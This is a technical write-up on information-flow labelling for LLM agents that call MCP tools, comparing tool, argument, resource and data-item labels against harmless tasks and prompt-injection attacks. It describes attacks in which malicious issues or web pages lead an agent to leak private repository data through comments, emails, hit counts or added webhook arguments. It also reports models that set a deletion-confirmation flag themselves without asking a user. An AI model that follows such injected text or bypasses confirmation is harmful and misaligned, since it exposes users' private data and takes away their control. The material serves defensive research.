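A single data item often contains text from more than one writer. A web page can include readers' comments, and a colleague's email can quote one from a stranger. The email's body is a single field, so its label has to cover both writers. Structured fields are easier to label. Zhong and colleagues suggest treating an email's subject and body as untrusted but its sender field as trusted, because the strict format of an address leaves little room for instructions.

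Labels could also record the author of each item. Costa and colleagues describe an integrity label that lists everyone who may have written the data. Combining two items means taking the union of their writers, whereas combining reader sets means taking the intersection:

```
Issue by a maintainer: {maintainer}      Reply by a stranger: {stranger}
Summary of both: {maintainer} ∪ {stranger} = {maintainer, stranger}
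```

A monitor could use a rule that trusts a data item only if everyone who could have written it is on an approved list. It would then trust a maintainer's issue even in a public repository, but not a stranger's reply to that issue. GitHub's current labels mark both as untrusted. GitHub's lockdown mode removes text by people who can't push code, whereas a label would let the agent keep a stranger's bug report while limiting what the report can affect.

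Costa and colleagues didn't use author labels in their tests and treated the body of every email as untrusted. In one task, the user wanted a password reset link from the inbox, and the agent failed to return the right one because it couldn't tell trusted senders from untrusted ones. Mail servers can often verify a sender's address, so an author label could have helped, though not with an email in which a trusted sender had pasted someone else's link.

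### The mixed search result

In T3, the user wants to quote one public hit in a public issue. Assume that the monitor applies the basic rule, uses reader sets and can hide items because they are private as well as because they are untrusted. The result depends on what the main model reads:

| What the model reads | Label of the conversation before `add_comment` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both hits | untrusted, readable by the user and colleagues | false block |
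| The public hit only | untrusted, readable by everyone | allowed |
| Neither hit | trusted, readable by everyone | allowed |

T3 passes only if the private hit stays hidden from the model. If the model reads neither hit, it can put the variable containing the public text into the comment, but it needs some visible information, such as the name of the public repository, to choose the right variable. If there are several public hits, the quarantined model can pick the best one, but it must not compare them with the private hit, because its answer would then be private too. The other four tasks have the same results as with resource labels. T1 and T2 pass, and the monitor stops T4 and T5.

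The model also has to see the list to use part of it. In the search example, the list itself is private because one of its hits is, so FIDES would hide the entire list in one variable. To avoid this, the server has to explicitly label the list as public and leave only the second hit private. The model can then see that there is a second hit but can't read it.

The number of hits can be useful information. Costa and colleagues show a Slack task in which the user asks the agent to add Alice to the channel with the fewest messages. They ran it with the simpler planner, which can pass variables along but never look inside them. The model could still choose the right channel by counting the variables. FIDES also lets the model count variables, and this can leak a secret. Suppose a stranger's issue asks the agent to search for the name of a rumoured takeover target and post the number of matches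 in a comment. The agent has read only an untrusted issue and a list labelled public, so the basic rule allows the comment. Anyone who knows how many public files match can then work out whether any private ones do, and can repeat the search with other names.

Variable names can leak information too. FIDES builds them from the tool's name, the item's position and the name of the field. If a search tool grouped its results by repository, a private repository's name would appear in the variable name even though the repository's contents were hidden.

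Labelling the list as private would stop these leaks, but it would also hide the public hit and make T3 fail. The server could instead leave private hits out of the result, which would protect both their text and how many there are. But the agent would then need another way to search private repositories when the user wants it to.

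## Can splitting tools or sessions replace finer labels?

An agent with separate search tools for public and private repositories could do T3 without mixing the results. The public search would leave out private hits, and the private search would remain available if the user wanted it. With this approach, the owner keeps the labels coarse and changes the tools, sessions or arrangement of agents until each label accurately describes everything it covers.

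### Splitting a tool in two

Ntousakis suggests replacing a file-reading tool that can open any repository with `get_public_file` and `get_private_file`. A label on the whole tool is then accurate for every call:

```
get_file             (untrusted, private)
get_public_file      (untrusted, public)
get_private_file     (trusted, private)
```

Ntousakis expects this to make policies more predictable and easier to analyse, because a gateway has the labels before the agent makes a call. Splitting the tools also lets a scanner, which can't use resource labels, clear an agent that has only the public repository tools.

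The server has to enforce the split. Otherwise, an attacker could post an issue that instructs the agent to open a private repository with `get_public_file`, and the monitor would treat the file as public. The server can look up the repository's visibility first, just as it would to produce a resource label. It could also run the public reading tools without the user's login, so GitHub would block access to private repositories. The server should return the same error for a private repository as for one that doesn't exist. If the errors differed, an attacker could post an issue that gets the agent to try a list of project names and report which ones exist.

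Suppose the owner splits all five repository tools in the example agent and keeps one session label with plain yes-or-no values:

| Task | Session label before the last call | Last call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, harmless | untrusted, public | `create_public_pull_request` | allowed |
| T2, harmless | untrusted, private | `send_email` | false block |
| T3, harmless | untrusted, public | `add_public_comment` | allowed |
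| T4, attack | untrusted, private | `create_public_pull_request` | attack stopped |
| T5, attack | untrusted, private | `send_email` | attack stopped |

The user asked for a search of all repositories, so T3 passes only if the agent searches the public ones, posts the comment, and then searches the private ones. If it runs both searches first, the session becomes private and the monitor blocks the comment.

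T2 stays blocked because it needs the web page and the private note in the same email. Splitting `send_email` into an internal and an external tool would help if every colleague could read every private repository. If access differs between teams, the agent needs a separate email tool for each audience.

Data can also leak between private repositories. Suppose a contractor has access to only one of the user's private repositories and posts a malicious issue there. The agent then copies files from another private repository into a pull request that the contractor can read. Every tool it uses is labeled "private", so the monitor detects no public sink and misses the attack. Reader sets would catch it, as would a separate set of tools for each audience.

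Splitting five of the seven tools by visibility gives the agent 12 tools. With a separate set of repository tools for each of 20 audiences, it would have 5 × 20 + 2 = 102. The model has to read every tool's description and choose the right tool. Ntousakis points out that the model then needs each repository's classification, or the owner has to decide in advance which tools each task may use. Ntousakis does not measure how often a model would choose the wrong tool.

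### One repository per session

After demonstrating the GitHub attack, Invariant Labs proposed a rule that needs no labels. A monitor compares the `owner` and `repo` arguments of every repository call in a session and raises a violation if any two calls are to different repositories.

The rule allows T1 because it uses one repository. It stops T4 when the agent tries to open the private repository, even if the user named both repositories in the request. But T2 and T5 also open only one repository each, and the rule doesn't cover web pages or email, so it allows both the harmless email and the attack.

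Whether the monitor allows T3 depends on how the owner treats `search_code`, which has no `repo` argument. If the owner exempts it from the rule, T3 passes, but a malicious issue could get the agent to search private code and post the results in a comment. If the owner counts a search as opening every repository, the monitor blocks T3.

The rule prevents many leaks because nearly everything in a repository has the same readers, so copying text from one part to another usually reveals nothing. Private security alerts in a public repository are an exception, because an agent could copy one into a public comment without leaving the repository.

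The rule also blocks harmless work that needs two repositories at once, such as fixing a bug that requires reading a library in another public repository, or updating a private roadmap from public bug reports. Split tools allow both, because the library is public and the roadmap update goes to a private repository. The looser default in GitHub's Agentic Workflows would allow the bug fix but not the roadmap update.

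An access token limited to one repository has a similar effect. GitHub enforces it, so it still works if the agent's own monitor fails. Invariant Labs argues that token permissions are often too rigid and recommends checking calls during the session, which its own product does. A session rule is more convenient because the user can switch repositories by starting a new session, without a new token. Neither limit holds if the agent saves notes for later sessions.

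### Coarse and fine labels in ordinary programs

Two sources can also go to separate agents or computations, each with its own label. Ntousakis suggests, as future work, that an agent in a confidential session could get public information by starting a second, less confidential session with a different agent. The monitor would still have to check what passes between them. If the first agent has read a private takeover plan, its question to the second might name the target company. If the second agent reads the open web, its answer has to be treated as untrusted.

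Research on ordinary programs gives this idea a theoretical basis. A fine-grained system labels every value separately. A coarse-grained system has one label for a whole computation, which rises whenever the computation reads something more restricted, much like an agent's session label. Suppose a program has a public value `x` and a secret value `y`. It calculates `y + 1` and then `x + 1`:

| System | Label of `y + 1` | Label of `x + 1` |
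|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | secret | public |
| Coarse-grained | secret | secret |

The coarse-grained system labels `x + 1` secret only because the program has already read `y`. For decades, researchers believed that coarse-grained systems necessarily block more harmless programs than fine-grained ones.

Rajani and Garg (2018), in *Types for Information Flow Control*, showed how to translate programs in both directions between fine-grained and coarse-grained type systems, which check a program before it runs. Vassena, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back*, did the same for monitors that check labels while a program runs, which is closer to how an agent's monitor works. In both cases, the translated program computes the same results, and its labels still guarantee noninterference, which means that changing a secret input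 can't change a public output. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes.

The coarse-grained system must be able to limit how far a label spreads. Both papers use an operation called `toLabeled`, which runs part of the program in a separate context. In the system that Vassena and colleagues describe, if the current label is c, the rules are:

```
open a value with label ℓ:    the current label becomes c ⊔ ℓ

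toLabeled(e):                 run e, starting with label c
                              e finishes with label c′
                              seal its result with label c′
                              return the current label to c
```

If the program calculates `y + 1` inside `toLabeled`, it gets a sealed secret result and the current label stays public, so `x + 1` is public too. The rest of the program can store the sealed result or pass it on, but opening it raises the current label.

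The translation reproduces fine-grained tracking by wrapping every expression in its own `toLabeled` block. Vassena and colleagues call this a naive algorithm for dividing a program into small compartments. The reverse translation requires the fine-grained system to have an operation that deliberately raises the current label.

The label on a sealed result can reveal information. If a computation opens a private file only when a customer is in debt, a "private" label on its result shows that the customer is in debt. Vassena and colleagues deal with this by raising the current label whenever the program inspects the label of a sealed result. Declassification is a bigger gap, because an agent's system must allow it, and Rajani and Garg leave open whether their equivalence holds in systems that do.

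### Why the result doesn't carry over to a language model

The translation works because the program's text shows which values each expression uses. For example, `x + 1` doesn't use `y`. A language model's answer doesn't show which inputs the model used, so even a fine-grained system must give the answer the combined label of everything the model read, and a faithful translation does the same. Running the model inside `toLabeled` would stop that label from spreading to the rest of the session, but the answer itself would keep it.

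A second difficulty is that the model in an agent loop reads the whole conversation before choosing each tool call, so every step may depend on everything before it. Even fine-grained labels would build up quickly in an ordinary program if it consulted all its data before each decision.

Someone therefore has to decide what each model call may read before the model reads it. A translator can't work this out from a program's text, because what is relevant depends on the user's request and often on the data itself. For agents, the equivalence means a coarse-grained system can match a fine-grained one once the work is divided, but it doesn't show how to divide it.

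### A coarse-grained library for agents

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies these ideas in a system called ELBA. The model writes a short program instead of requesting tools one at a time. The program is in Haskell, a language whose types show what effects a program can have, such as writing a file. ELBA runs the program only if its type matches what the developer allowed. The program can call the model again to deal with new data, and this subagent has the same restrictions or stricter ones.

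ELBA tracks information flow with LIO, an existing coarse-grained Haskell library. LIO keeps one current label for confidentiality and integrity and checks it at run time. Fetching a page from an untrusted site lowers the program's integrity, and LIO then stops the program from writing to a destination that requires higher integrity.

ELBA can run a subagent inside `toLabeled` to read untrusted data and return a sealed result without changing the main agent's label. FIDES does something similar with a quarantined model, but that model can't use tools. ELBA's subagent can use them because LIO checks every call against the subagent's own label.

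In T2, a subagent could read the web page and the private note, then return a sealed summary. The main agent would pass the summary to `send_email` without opening it, and the tool would check whether the colleague may read it. Even with this isolation, T2 needs reader sets. In T5, the page might contain an instruction for the subagent to email the attacker directly, but by then the subagent's label is untrusted and private, so the monitor blocks the email.

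Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on the 21 harmless Slack tasks in AgentDojo and compared it with CaMeL. The table shows how many tasks each completed:

| Model | CaMeL, policies on | ELBA, policies on | ELBA, policies off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 5 | 10 | 18 |
| Opus 4.8 | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| GPT 5.4 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| Sonnet 5 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

With policies on, ELBA completed nearly twice as many tasks as CaMeL, but its policies prevented it from completing about 40% of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coarse labels, because the two systems also had different policies and ways of planning. CaMeL writes its whole program before it reads any data, whereas ELBA can write more code as results arrive. The extra model calls made ELBA's total running time about three times as long.

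All four models resisted every standard AgentDojo attack even with policies off, so Zhou and colleagues simulated a worse case. Whenever a subagent received an injected instruction, they deleted its real task, leaving only the attacker's text. With policies off, between 114 and 310 of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded. With policies on, none did, but the share of user tasks completed fell from 73% to 44%. This is strong evidence that the labels stop attacks even when the attacker fully controls a subagent, at least for the attacks in this suite.

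### Simulating more agents and different tool assignments

If each agent has its own label, dividing the work among more agents should slow label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested this in a simulation without language models. They generated random tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls, in which some calls needed the results of others, and marked some calls as sensitive. A sensitive call gave its agent a "high" label, which the agent kept for the rest of the task and passed on with any context it sent.

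They varied the number of agents from 5 to 20 and tried nine fixed patterns of connections, including a ring, a star with a central coordinator, and a mesh in which every agent could contact every other. They assigned the sensitive calls either at random or in clusters, so that a few agents handled most of them. They measured lost utility as:

```
loss = (calls that introduce a high label or run under one) / (all calls)
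```

Loss fell as the number of agents rose, because each agent's separate context helped contain the labels. Clustering the sensitive calls reduced loss further in every arrangement. In the example agent, this would mean giving the private repository tools to one agent and the public ones to another.

Direct connections also helped, because any agent that relays sensitive context takes on its label. Across the nine patterns, the correlation between loss and the share of possible connections that existed was as strong as −0.96. But every connection is another channel to monitor, and a mesh grows from 10 connections with 5 agents to 190 with 20.

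Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design can reduce label creep but can't remove the need for declassification. Their measure makes part of this conclusion inevitable because it counts every sensitive call as lost utility, even a payroll lookup that the policy would allow. In the tests that varied the number of agents, 10 of the 20 calls were sensitive, so the measured loss could not fall below 50%. Some of the counted calls might be blocked by a policy, but the simulation has no real policies, so it can't show how many tasks would fail.

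The simulation also cannot show how well real models would cope with the division of work. Its agents always chose the right tool and passed on the right context, whereas real ones may lose details at each handover. It assumed that moving from one agent to another carried no label unless the next call needed earlier results. In practice, a coordinating model may read those results to decide which agent should act next, and its instructions would then carry the results' labels.

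## How much work do the labels take, and how accurate are they?

Labelling the example agent's seven tools could take a few minutes or become a small programming project, depending on the level. The table counts what someone has to write, using PACT's contracts for arguments and Microsoft's labelling gateway for data items:

| Level | What someone writes | Count for the seven tools |
|---|---|---|
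| Whole tool | whether it returns untrusted content, returns private data or can send data out | 7 × 3 = 21 yes-or-no marks |
| Argument | a role for each argument and a trust level for each tool's results | 12 + 7 = 19 entries |
| Resource | a way to find out who can read each type of resource | 2 lookups (a repository's readers, and the account behind an email address) and a fixed label for web pages |
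| Data item | a result format, a labelling function and a policy for each tool | 7 × 3 = 21 schemas and pieces of code |

The totals are misleading because the items take such different amounts of work. Marking `fetch_page` as untrusted takes seconds, but a labelling function is a program that someone has to write and test.

None of these counts depends on how many repositories the user has or how many emails arrive. A function written once for a search tool can label every later result, so Ntousakis's objection that labels on data don't scale is strongest when people label the data by hand.

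### What the gateway needs

Microsoft's gateway adds labels to the results of servers that don't provide any. To set up a new server, someone has to supply for each tool:

- an output schema, which describes the fields in the tool's results
- a Python function that works out the labels of the results from those of the arguments
- a policy for calls to the tool, either one of the built-in ones or a new one in Rego, a language for writing access rules

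The schema gives the labels something to attach to. If `search_code` returned its hits as one block of text, the function couldn't label each hit separately. With a schema that lists the hits and their repositories, the function might work like this:

```
for each hit i:
    if the hit's repository is public:
        $.hits[i] = untrusted, readable by everyone
    otherwise:
        $.hits[i] = trusted, readable by the repository's readers
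```

This function also needs the repository lookup, so the work at one level adds to the work at another. A policy can also need outside information. The Teams policy, which compares a channel's members with a message's permitted readers, takes about a dozen statements and a call to the Teams server. So far, Microsoft has set up the gateway for only some of the tools in its Work IQ servers, which give agents access to workplace data such as email and Teams messages.

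### How long labelling takes

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) reports the largest timed exercise, which labelled whole tools. The labels recorded whether each of 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. A language model drafted the labels with explanations, and three reviewers checked the drafts and settled disagreements by majority vote. The manual checks took 71 hours, or about 21 seconds per tool. At that rate, checking the example agent's tools would take two and a half minutes.

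A simple tool such as `read_file` took about 10 seconds to label, but a search tool that covered several sources took 50 to 60. Tools like `search_code` therefore take the longest to label, and a single label also fits them worst. The reviewers saw the model's answer before giving their own, which saves time but may make them more likely to agree with it.

For argument labels, Fan and colleagues report that setting up contracts for the 15 tools in their week-long trial took 75 minutes, or five minutes per tool. That is about 14 times as long as checking a tool label, but the ratio is only a rough guide because the two teams worked on different tools and started from different drafts. Microsoft doesn't report how long it takes to write the gateway's functions and policies.

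The total labeling time for an agent depends on how many servers it uses. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the official registry and could start 195 of them. The median server had 8 tools, but 5% had 46 or more and the largest had 300. At five minutes per tool, the median server would take 40 minutes to label and the largest 25 hours.

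### Which errors block work and which let attacks through

Programs can draft labels faster than people, but they make mistakes. PACT drafts a tool's contract from its name, description, and argument names and types. Fixed rules handle clear argument names such as `recipient` and `password`. A name like `query` is ambiguous because it can be harmless text in one tool and a database command in another, so PACT assigns it a cautious role.

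PACT wrote 74 contracts this way for the AgentDojo tests. On the 20 real MCP tools, Fan and colleagues found that it assigned the right provenance 77.4% of the time and the right role 87.1% of the time. The smallest sample that would give both percentages is 31 arguments, so the figures may be quite imprecise. They measure how often the labels were right, which differs from how often the monitor made the right decision because many wrong labels never affect a call.

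At 87.1% accuracy, one or two of the example agent's 12 roles would be wrong. The owner could find and correct them before the agent starts work. Provenance is harder to correct because PACT has to work it out for every new value while the agent is running.

The effect of an error depends on its direction:

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Content labelled as a target | the email's `body` may no longer draw on a web page | T2 is a false block |
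| Target labelled as content | a web page may choose the `recipient` | T5 is a missed attack |
| Source trusted too little | PACT can't trace the colleague's address to the user's request | T2 is a false block |
| Source trusted too much | text from `fetch_page` counts as the user's own words | T5 is a missed attack |

In the AgentDojo runs, wrong roles caused false blocks, as expected from cautious rules. Fan and colleagues think the most important remaining risk is a contract that gives a tool's results too much trust. PACT has no second check for this error, although it does block a call if the contract has no entry for an argument.

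They also introduced role errors on purpose. The table shows the percentage of harmless tasks completed and of attacks stopped, with PACT's additional safety rules switched on:

| Roles changed | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 10% at random | 95.5 | 94.5 |
| 20% at random | 91 | 90.5 |
| 50% at random | 72 | 88 |
| Every target labelled as content | 100 | 40 |
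| Every content argument labelled as a target | 40 | 100 |

PACT's measured error rate of 12.9% falls between the 10% and 20% rows, but its errors are unlikely to be random. A rule that mislabels an argument called `to` will mislabel it in every tool that uses the name. An average accuracy of 87.1% could therefore include consistent errors on the arguments that attackers want to control.

### How far raters agree

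Labels often have no answer key, so researchers measure whether two raters agree. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) labelled all 3,264 tools in a benchmark where agents choose between tools of different power. Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted a class ("read", "write" or "administer") and a privilege cost from 1 to 10 for each tool. One of the researchers checked a sample and clarified the instructions before the team finalised the labels.

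An independent person then rated 150 of the tools without seeing the labels, and chose the same class for 82% of them. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about 40%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.70, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the study labelled the tool "write" and the rater labelled it "administer". Parkinson and colleagues call their labels conservative because the labels assign less privilege. But erring in this direction is dangerous for a monitor that restricts administrative tools, because it would leave some powerful tools unrestricted.

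The 82% measures agreement about how powerful tools are, judged mostly from written descriptions. It doesn't show how accurately a model would identify untrusted sources, private data or sinks, or whether real tools behave as described. The study also used the labels only as advice to the agent. With 30% of the label values replaced by random numbers, two small models still chose overpowered tools less often than they did without labels. Enforced labels have less room for error, because an attacker needs only one label that is too permissive.

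*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about which questions are harder for raters. Two language models with access to the source code of 366 MCP tools judged whether each tool was destructive and what kind of confirmation its code required. Destructive actions included sending messages and running arbitrary commands as well as deleting data. The models agreed on destructiveness for 89% of the tools (kappa 0.70) and on the kind of confirmation for 95% (kappa 0.93).

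Two people then labelled 60 of these tools together. For the kind of confirmation, they agreed with the models' final label on 58 tools. They were sure whether a tool was destructive in 56 cases, and agreed with the models in 51 of those. In the other five, the models had called an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless. Raters seem to agree more easily about what code does than about how much harm it could do, so the label "returns repository files" may be much more reliable than "safe to run without asking", even when the same model writes both.

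Simple rules did much worse at finding destructive tools. Yao and colleagues had selected their sample with a program that looked for clues such as verbs, annotations and descriptions. When they listed every tool in 40 repositories, they found it had missed 83% of the destructive ones. An owner who used such a program to choose which tools to label would leave most of the destructive ones unlabelled.

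### Starting with safe defaults

An owner can avoid labelling everything at once by deriving a first set of rules from the hints that some MCP servers already provide. Microsoft suggests these:

| Hints | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read-only and closed-world | always allow |
| Read-only and open-world | allow only if all arguments are public |
| Destructive | ask the user |

The rule for open-world tools suits `fetch_page` because it keeps private text out of web addresses. The suggested rules don't cover tools that only add something, such as `send_email` and `add_comment`, if their servers mark them as non-destructive. Those tools are sinks, so the owner still has to write policies for them.

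In Afsar's sample, 58.8% of the 2,766 tools had no hints. On each server, either all the tools had hints or none did, so an owner is likely to have complete hints from some servers and none from others. Under MCP's defaults, every tool on an unannotated server counts as destructive and open-world, so the agent would have to ask before using any of them.

To estimate the effects of this caution, Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with 25 open-source applications that run agents, and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval by default. If every application asked for approval of each tool that wasn't annotated as read-only or non-destructive, the share would fall to 5.4%. But users would also be asked to approve harmless tools more often. Among tools that the selection program had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs that led to an approval request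 would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

The false blocks and needless questions show where more detailed labels would help. The owner can start with coarse labels, see which harmless tasks they obstruct, and refine only the labels responsible. Fan and colleagues prove that this can be safe for PACT. If each more detailed contract still prevents untrusted data from filling the arguments that carry authority, refining the contracts can only reduce the set of blocked calls:

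```
blocked by coarse contracts  ⊇  blocked by detailed contracts
```

The proof assumes that the detailed contracts are correct and that the monitor tracks provenance the same way throughout. If the owner mistakes a recipient for content while refining a contract, the change removes a false block but also makes the monitor miss an attack.

In the example agent, the owner could start with the 21 marks on whole tools. Looking up repository visibility would then allow the bug fix in T1, and the same lookup would work for all five repository tools. The email in T2 also needs reader lists and a way to match the colleague's address to an account. Only T3 needs labels on separate data items, and only for `search_code`, so the owner would have to write one detailed labelling function instead of seven. For T3, the agent must also be able to hide the private search result from its model.

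### Leaving a label unknown

Assuming the worst about a missing label can stop an agent long before that label matters. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) designed APPA (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra) for gradual labelling. It instead records that part of the label is unknown, lets the agent continue, and resolves the unknown part only when a policy check needs it.

APPA's partial label has two parts. L contains the readers and trust level established so far, and U lists the sources whose labels are still unknown. The monitor updates them as follows:

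```
combine two values:         (L, U) and (L′, U′)  →  (L ∧ L′, U ∪ U′)
resolve a source as λ:      L  →  L ∧ λ,   where λ ≤ ceiling
```

The symbol ∧ combines labels, and λ ≤ ceiling means that λ is at least as restrictive as the ceiling. A trusted procedure called a cast works out λ, for example by looking up a document's readers or running a classifier. The ceiling limits how permissive the cast's answer can be. If no suitable cast exists or the cast fails, the monitor refuses the call.

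Suppose the owner has labelled every tool in the example agent except `fetch_page`. T2 could then run like this:

| Step | Established label | Unknown sources |
|---|---|---|
| After `fetch_page` | trusted, readable by everyone | `fetch_page` |
| After `get_file` | trusted, readable by the note's readers | `fetch_page` |
| During the check on `send_email` | suspicious, readable by the note's readers | none |

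At the last step, a cast has classified the page as suspicious and public. The colleague may read the note, so a policy that checks only the recipient's right to read would allow the email. In T5, the same policy would block the email whatever label the cast gave the page, because resolving an unknown source can never add the attacker to the note's readers.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that any check that passes with partial labels would also pass with every tool fully labelled. This holds only if each cast returns a label at least as restrictive as the one full labelling would have given. If a classifier labels a private file public, and its ceiling permits that label, the proof does not apply. APPA lets the owner put off writing labels, but it still needs accurate answers at the sinks.

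In tests of APPA, no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with its protections on, and the agent completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and prompt. The main experiments test APPA's ways of recovering from a blocked call, such as reading untrusted data in a separate branch. They don't vary the share of unlabelled tools, so they can't show how much labelling work the design would save.

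*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, January 2026) instead proposes making MCP server developers state any doubt about their labels. Servers would have to describe each tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and how far its output can be trusted. A tag such as "contains personal information" could be set to "yes", "no" or "unsure", and "unsure" could make the agent ask the user. The developer of a calendar server, for example, can't know in advance whether an event's title will reveal a medical appointment.

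Allowing "unsure" means authors don't have to guess, but it also lets them meet the requirement by marking everything "unsure" and leaving users to answer the questions. Doshi and colleagues checked their design in a formal model of a calendar agent, where the rules blocked leaks and still allowed the agent to reschedule a meeting and email the participants. This shows that the rules can work together, but it doesn't measure how often real authors would choose "unsure".

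### Who should write the labels

Ji and colleagues say that developers or service providers should ideally label tools, because they have access to the internal specifications. Everyone who uses a server could also reuse its author's labels. Ji and colleagues often lacked these specifications for the tools in their own tests, so a language model drafted the labels and people verified them.

The knowledge of a tool's author is useful only if the author is honest. Doshi and colleagues think an organisation can probably trust labels on tools it built itself, but that tools from an open market need further safeguards, such as approved vendors or certified labels. Policies raise the same concern, because Microsoft's design lets a server supply the policy for its own tools along with their labels. A malicious server could supply a policy that allows everything.

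The deploying organisation knows things that a server author can't, such as which email addresses belong to colleagues and which actions need approval. It can accept an author's labels that make a rule stricter and review those that would make one looser. APPA's ceilings can enforce this by letting the organisation cap how permissive an answer may be, even when someone else's program supplies the answer.

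When the work is divided, each side can also easily assume that the other has done it. Yao and colleagues quote the documentation of a mapping server that skips its own confirmation by default, on the assumption that the agent's software will request one. But 32 of the 41 applications and developer kits they examined had no approval step by default. The organisation has to check the combination it deploys, including what happens when a label or a confirmation is missing.

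Users are poorly equipped to label dozens of tools, but they can answer a question about a single release, as in the Teams example. The answer has to come from the user, not the model. Yao and colleagues tested a server that would delete a note only if the call included a confirmation flag. When the malicious text didn't mention the flag, models attempted 169 injected deletions. In 127 of them, the model set the flag without asking anyone and the deletion succeeded.

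## What makes labels wrong after they are written?

A label that was correct when written can become wrong if the tool, its data or its audience changes. Users can see when an outdated label wrongly blocks an action, but an attack it fails to block usually leaves no visible sign.

### Servers that give false hints

Some labels are false from the start. An MCP server can describe a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files when the agent calls it. When tool annotations were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. According to Model Context Protocol, the compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

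Suppose the server behind `fetch_page` falsely sets `openWorldHint` to false, so the monitor treats web pages as trusted. In T5, the session label before the email is then trusted and private, so the basic rule allows the attack. PACT's argument check would be less exposed because, even if it misclassified the page as internal tool output, its default rules don't let such output determine a recipient. Resource and data item labels are just as vulnerable as tool labels if the same untrustworthy server supplies them.

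*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools on remote servers. The `destructiveHint` label applies only to tools that aren't read-only, so only 12.9% of the tools had a meaningful one, and 3.1% of the tools declared a destructive operation. The researchers called none of the tools, so the census doesn't show how many hints are false. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that clients check a tool's metadata before showing the tool to a model, and restrict or disable any tool that departs from its declared behaviour.

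### Updates that add arguments or fields

An honest server can also make its labels wrong by releasing a new version. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official MCP registry. Of these, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network address, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Many of these changes may be harmless, such as a reworded description. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so it can't show whether the tools themselves changed.

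*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined the tools in 604 releases of 39 MCP servers and found 1,197 changes to input schemas, the formal descriptions of a tool's arguments. At least 76 of these changes kept every old call valid but added or widened an argument that carries authority. For example, Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, added a `shell` argument that lets the agent choose the command interpreter. An existing rule for the `command` argument may have assumed a particular interpreter. Over the same releases, only two changes made a tool's hints more cautious. The changes to authority-carrying arguments were concentrated in a few servers, so the study can't give a rate for MCP as a whole.

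Suppose an update gives the example agent's `list_issues` an optional `webhook_url` argument, and the server sends a copy of the results to that address. A malicious public issue could then tell the agent to list a private repository's issues and send them to the attacker:

| Level | State of the labels after the update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tool | `list_issues` still isn't marked as a sink | missed attack |
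| Argument | `webhook_url` has no role | attack stopped if the monitor refuses unknown arguments, otherwise missed |
| Resource | the monitor has the repository's readers but no rule for the new destination | missed attack |
| Data item | the labels cover the returned issues but arrive after the server has sent the copy | missed attack |

Refusing unknown arguments also causes a false block when the user wants to use the new feature.

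New result fields mainly affect data item labels. In T3, the server has to label the list of search hits as public so that the model can see it. If an update adds a field containing extracts from related private files, the field inherits the list's "public" label and the monitor misses a leak. If the client instead treats new fields as private, it hides them and may block harmless work. Comparing schemas often won't reveal this change, because few tools declare the format of their results. Only 234 of the 1,856 tools sampled in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) did.

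### The same call with a different effect

A tool's behaviour can change even if the agent's call doesn't. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found that when the agent leaves out the `private` argument, version 1.4.0 of GitHub's MCP server creates a private repository, while 1.3.0 creates a public one. Suppose the agent prepares a call for version 1.4.0, and the operator rolls the server back to 1.3.0 while the call is waiting for approval. The server then creates a public repository, although the user approved a private one. A label based on version 1.4.0 would wrongly mark the repository as private, and the agent could then publish private files there.

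In that case the tool's description differed between versions, so comparing them could have caught the problem. Kim and Kang also found cases where the behaviour changed but the description did not. One version of DBHub, a database server, modified a database in read-only mode, whereas a later version refused the same call. Labels at every level can fail this way, because they all depend on assumptions about what the server's code does.

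One remedy is to retest tools before use. *ProbeID* (2026) reports that such checks cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7% in an experiment with altered tools. But one version of the check refused only three of seven tools that had changed in the registry. It had only one earlier test result for three of the four tools it accepted, which left its threshold too loose for any difference to trigger a refusal.

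### Audiences that change after a lookup

A resource label describes an access list at one moment, and people can edit the list before the agent uses the label:

| Change after the lookup | Result of using the old label |
|---|---|
| The source repository becomes public | false block |
| Someone loses access to the source repository | missed attack if the agent sends that person the data |
| The destination repository becomes public | missed attack |
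| Someone leaves the destination channel | false block, or a needless question to the user |

These changes also affect data item labels that use reader sets. A worst-case label on a whole tool stays correct because it already covers both public and private repositories. Argument roles also stay correct because they don't depend on access lists, but they can't be used to detect the leak.

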